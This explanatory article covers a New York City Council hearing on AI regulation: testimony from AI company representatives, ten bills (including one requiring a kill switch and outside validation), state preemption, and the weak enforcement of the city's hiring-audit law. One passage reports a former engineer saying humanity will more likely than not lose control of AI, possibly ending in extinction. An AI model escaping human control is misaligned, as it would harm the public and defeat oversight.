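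Menin wrote to the heads of five companies between 15 and 17 September. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) describes what followed. Meta agreed to send someone, but Google and Anthropic declined, and Menin authorized subpoenas for every company except Meta. OpenAI and Google then agreed to send someone on Sunday 27 September, and Anthropic did so late that night, hours before its subpoena was due. SpaceXAI, formed when Elon Musk's SpaceX merged with his AI company, had not replied, so Menin subpoenaed it the next day. Chen reported on the morning of the hearing that SpaceXAI had responded to the subpoena but was not expected to send anyone.

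The other four companies sent these people instead of their chief executives:

- Morgan Dwyer, OpenAI's head of policy development and operations
- Logan Graham, head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which looks for dangerous abilities in the company's models
- Alice Friend, who directs Google's policy on AI and emerging technology
- Shane Cahill, Meta's director of AI policy and legislation.

All 51 council members were invited to take part in the hearing, held as a Committee of the Whole, a format the council had not used since 2022. The hearing lasted just over ten hours and had 106 speakers, according to *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, an archive from the civic technology group BetaNYC.

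### What members asked, and what they heard

Former employees of AI companies spoke first. Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had resigned from Anthropic in September, said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, and that this could end in human extinction. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, rejected the argument that American companies must hurry because of China, saying the United States should not let them risk people's lives just because China might do so later.

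Menin then asked each company's representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", and none of the four gave a number. Dwyer answered "I don't know" and said it made no difference whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because none was acceptable. Menin called the response "flippant at best", according to ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026). Cahill said he did not have a precise framework for such a figure in front of him, which Menin called "troubling at best", as BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* reported.

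Dwyer's answer was better than Menin acknowledged. Nobody has a reliable way to calculate the chance of an unprecedented catastrophe, and a made-up figure would have been of little use to the council. Dwyer also said that companies should not train models unless they can make "an extremely strong case" that humans can keep control of them. That standard is stricter than anything in the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. Council members could usefully have asked what evidence would meet the standard and whether OpenAI's current models meet it.

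Menin also asked whether the companies had liability insurance for a catastrophe. None of the representatives could confirm that they did, according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that also testified. This was probably the more useful question, because one of the council's bills would let New Yorkers sue AI companies, and a right to sue is worth little if the damage is larger than the company can pay.

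Public Advocate Jumaane Williams asked the companies which guardrail they would resist hardest, and why. His office's account, NYC Public Advocate (2026), implies that lawmakers should aim for whichever one the companies named, which gives companies a reason not to answer frankly. The account does not report an answer.

The representatives said that their systems already improve people's lives and that safety is a priority. They were also open to some of the council's proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic had already said that advanced AI needs regulation, so this was less of a concession than it sounds.

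### The ten bills

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business group, commented on most of the bills by number in its testimony, *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026). The table combines this testimony with news reports. The subjects of bills 161, 2604 and 2606 are inferred by elimination.

| Introduction number | What it would do |
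|---|---|
| 2602 | Require outside validation, and a "kill switch" that lets a person turn the system off, before a company may market, sell or use AI in the city |
| 2599 and 2603 | Set rules for chatbots and make companies disclose more about their AI |
| 2600 and 2605 | Let New Yorkers sue when weak safeguards lead to harm, and pay whistleblowers a share of the fines |
| 2601 | Make city contractors report AI safety incidents within 24 hours |
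| 504 | Prohibit deceptive deepfakes |
| 2604 and 2606 | Probably: plan for AI emergencies, and protect workers who report dangers in good faith |
| 161 | Probably: make city agencies report how AI affects their workforce |

Council Member Carl Wilson's bill, which he said would give consumers more information about the safety of AI models, is probably 2599 or 2603.

Menin's bill, 2602, is the most ambitious. It would require outside validation even for a tool that sorts a dentist's appointments, while the RAISE Act lets a company release a frontier model without anyone else's approval. The Chamber objects, fairly, that the bill doesn't separate dangerous systems from harmless ones and that several of the bills would make companies meet standards that nobody has written yet.

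A developer could easily provide the kill switch for a chatbot that runs on its own servers. It would be harder for a model that anyone can download, because the developer can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The bill would work better if it required whoever runs the system to provide the switch.

The whistleblower payments could help the city learn about problems that companies hide. A similar program at the federal Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. But an engineer who reports an AI company may be risking very valuable stock, so a share of a modest city fine might not persuade many to come forward.

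All ten bills have had their hearing. Each still needs a committee vote and a majority of the full council. Mayor Zohran Mamdani could then sign it, veto it or let it become law without his signature. Unlike unfinished state bills, the ten bills will not lapse on 31 December, because the council's term runs until the end of 2029.

Menin can move quickly when she has the votes. On 12 November the council passed her ban on surveillance pricing, in which companies use personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. New York was the second city to ban it, according to Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing*. The council has not voted on the AI bills, possibly because it is rewriting them.

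### What a city may regulate

New York's constitution lets cities pass laws to protect the safety and well-being of people in them, but those laws may not conflict with state law. Courts also strike down a local law if the state has taken over regulation of the whole subject. In 2015 the state's highest court struck down Nassau County's limits on where sex offenders could live, because the state already had a comprehensive system for supervising them. In 2025 the same court let New York City limit emissions from large buildings, even though the state has its own climate law.

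It is unclear whether state law would override Menin's validation bill. A frontier developer would argue that the RAISE Act already settles its safety obligations. California's law, from which New York took most of its text, expressly overrides city and county rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and a company would probably argue that New York's law leaves cities no more room to regulate. The city would have a stronger case for regulating the thousands of ordinary AI tools that the RAISE Act doesn't cover, though validation is hardest to justify for those tools.

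The ban on surveillance pricing raises a similar problem. A retailer could argue that the state's rule on disclosing algorithmic prices allows the practice as long as customers know about it. The city could reply that the rule requires notice but does not authorize the practice.

A city rule that overlaps with existing law can cause problems even when it is legal. The watchdog group Reinvent Albany supported the aim of a council bill on AI in political advertising, but said the council had to take better account of existing law (Camarda (2026), in *Reinvent Albany Testimony on NYC Council Bills Regulating AI and Prediction Markets*).

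Courts treat city laws like state laws when they conflict with federal law, so an act of Congress that overrode state rules on AI development would probably override the city's too.

The city has the most freedom over its own operations. In November 2025 it adopted a package to oversee its agencies' use of AI, including standards sponsored by Menin (New York City Council, 2025). The 24-hour reporting rule for contractors would fit this approach because the city could write it into contracts. A frontier developer that sold AI to the city might then have to report the same incident to the city within 24 hours and to the state within 72 hours.

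### The Public Advocate's report

Williams had published his own proposals three weeks before the hearing. As public advocate, he is an elected watchdog who can introduce bills in the council but can't vote on them. *Artificially Inevitable* (NYC Public Advocate, 2026) argues that New York should act now because it is becoming a rival to Silicon Valley and Congress has passed no broad law on AI.

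Its main recommendations include closer oversight of the city's contracts with AI vendors, strong protection for personal data, and continuing education and training for residents and for workers in jobs exposed to AI. All are more modest than Menin's validation bill, and the city could start on the contracts and training without regulating any private company. The training would overlap with what Hochul's commission is considering, so the city and state would need to avoid paying for the same courses.

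The report uses a federal definition of risk that combines how likely an event is with how much harm it would do. This definition helps explain the argument between Menin and Dwyer. Menin wanted to know the likelihood, while Dwyer argued that the harm would be so great that even a small likelihood was too high.

At the hearing, Williams went further than these recommendations and said the city should limit people's exposure to AI until companies had shown it to be safe. His report also cites Local Law 144 as the first rule of its kind in the country. The law requires an outside check on AI, but it has not been effective.

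### What happened to Local Law 144

The council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

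The auditor first works out the selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool advances. Dividing that by the selection rate of the most successful group gives the impact ratio. Suppose a department store's tool screens 1,000 applicants:

| Group | Applicants | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 300 | 150 | 50% | 1.00 |
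| Black men | 300 | 90 | 30% | 0.60 |
| White women | 200 | 60 | 30% | 0.60 |
| Black women | 200 | 50 | 25% | 0.50 |

The audit must also compare applicants by sex alone and by race alone. Here, women as a whole have an impact ratio of 0.69 and Black applicants 0.67, so only the combined categories show that Black women are half as likely to advance as white men.

Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 has no pass mark, so the store could publish these results and keep using the tool. The store might still face a discrimination lawsuit under other laws, and the published figures would help the person suing. A good ratio doesn't show that a tool is useful for hiring, because picking applicants at random would also score close to 1.00 for every large group. The audit also doesn't have to cover age or disability.

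#### Few employers published anything

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster, Briana Vecchione and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the audit reports and notices to candidates that the law requires. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some probably used no such tool, and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. An employer whose managers glance at a résumé alongside the software's score can claim an exemption, and outsiders can't easily check. An employer with bad results has a strong reason to make that claim, since publishing them could lead to a lawsuit.

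The city did little to find out who was exempt. A December 2025 audit by State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli's office found that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints for enforcement, and had received two in two years. The auditors made test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's helpline, and three quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies.

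A system based on complaints was never likely to work well here, because a rejected applicant usually doesn't know that software made the decision, and an employer that wrongly claims an exemption won't notify her.

Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation, and each day of using an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so a full year could cost an employer up to $546,500. Most employers would take that seriously if they thought the city might collect it, so the fines were not the law's main weakness.

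Menin ran the department before Local Law 144 existed, and its current commissioner, Samuel Levine, was due to attend the October hearing. If the council has the city enforce her validation bill, it will need to pay for technical staff and tell them to look for violations themselves. A public register of validated systems would also help, because customers and competitors could see which products were missing.

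### Keeping AI companies in the city

Menin says she wants New York to remain the "AI capital of the world". She told Gioino that this goes "hand in hand" with regulation, because people are more willing to use products they trust (*New York City writes bill to rein in AI*, 2026). She pointed out that the city regulates everything from barber shops to nail salons.

The Chamber argues that separate city rules would conflict with state and federal ones, discourage investment and slow the adoption of AI, especially by small businesses. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion article in a publication for New York's start-ups, accepts that the city has reasons to worry about AI but says a permit system would hurt start-ups most.

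Trust is an advantage for some products. A hospital, for example, may be more willing to buy software that an independent expert has checked. But the check has to be a good one, and employers and applicants have had little reason to rely on the audits that the city's Local Law 144 requires.

The risk of companies moving away is probably smaller than the industry suggests. Menin's bill applies based on where a company sells or uses its AI, so a company that moved its office to New Jersey would still need validation to serve customers in Manhattan. To avoid the rule, it would have to stop doing business in the city, and few large developers would give up a market of more than eight million people.

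Small companies might leave the New York market. If validation cost $50,000, a start-up in Ohio with ten New York customers paying $2,000 a year each would lose money by staying. A start-up based in Brooklyn would probably have more of its customers in the city and would find it harder to leave. The cost would be negligible for OpenAI. The rule could therefore leave New Yorkers with fewer products and protect the largest companies from competition.

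The Chamber suggests limiting the bill to clearly defined high-risk uses and replacing the approval requirement with risk assessments that companies document. Narrowing the bill would spare most start-ups. But if companies could decide for themselves whether their products were high-risk, the city would repeat the mistake that let employers exempt themselves from Local Law 144.
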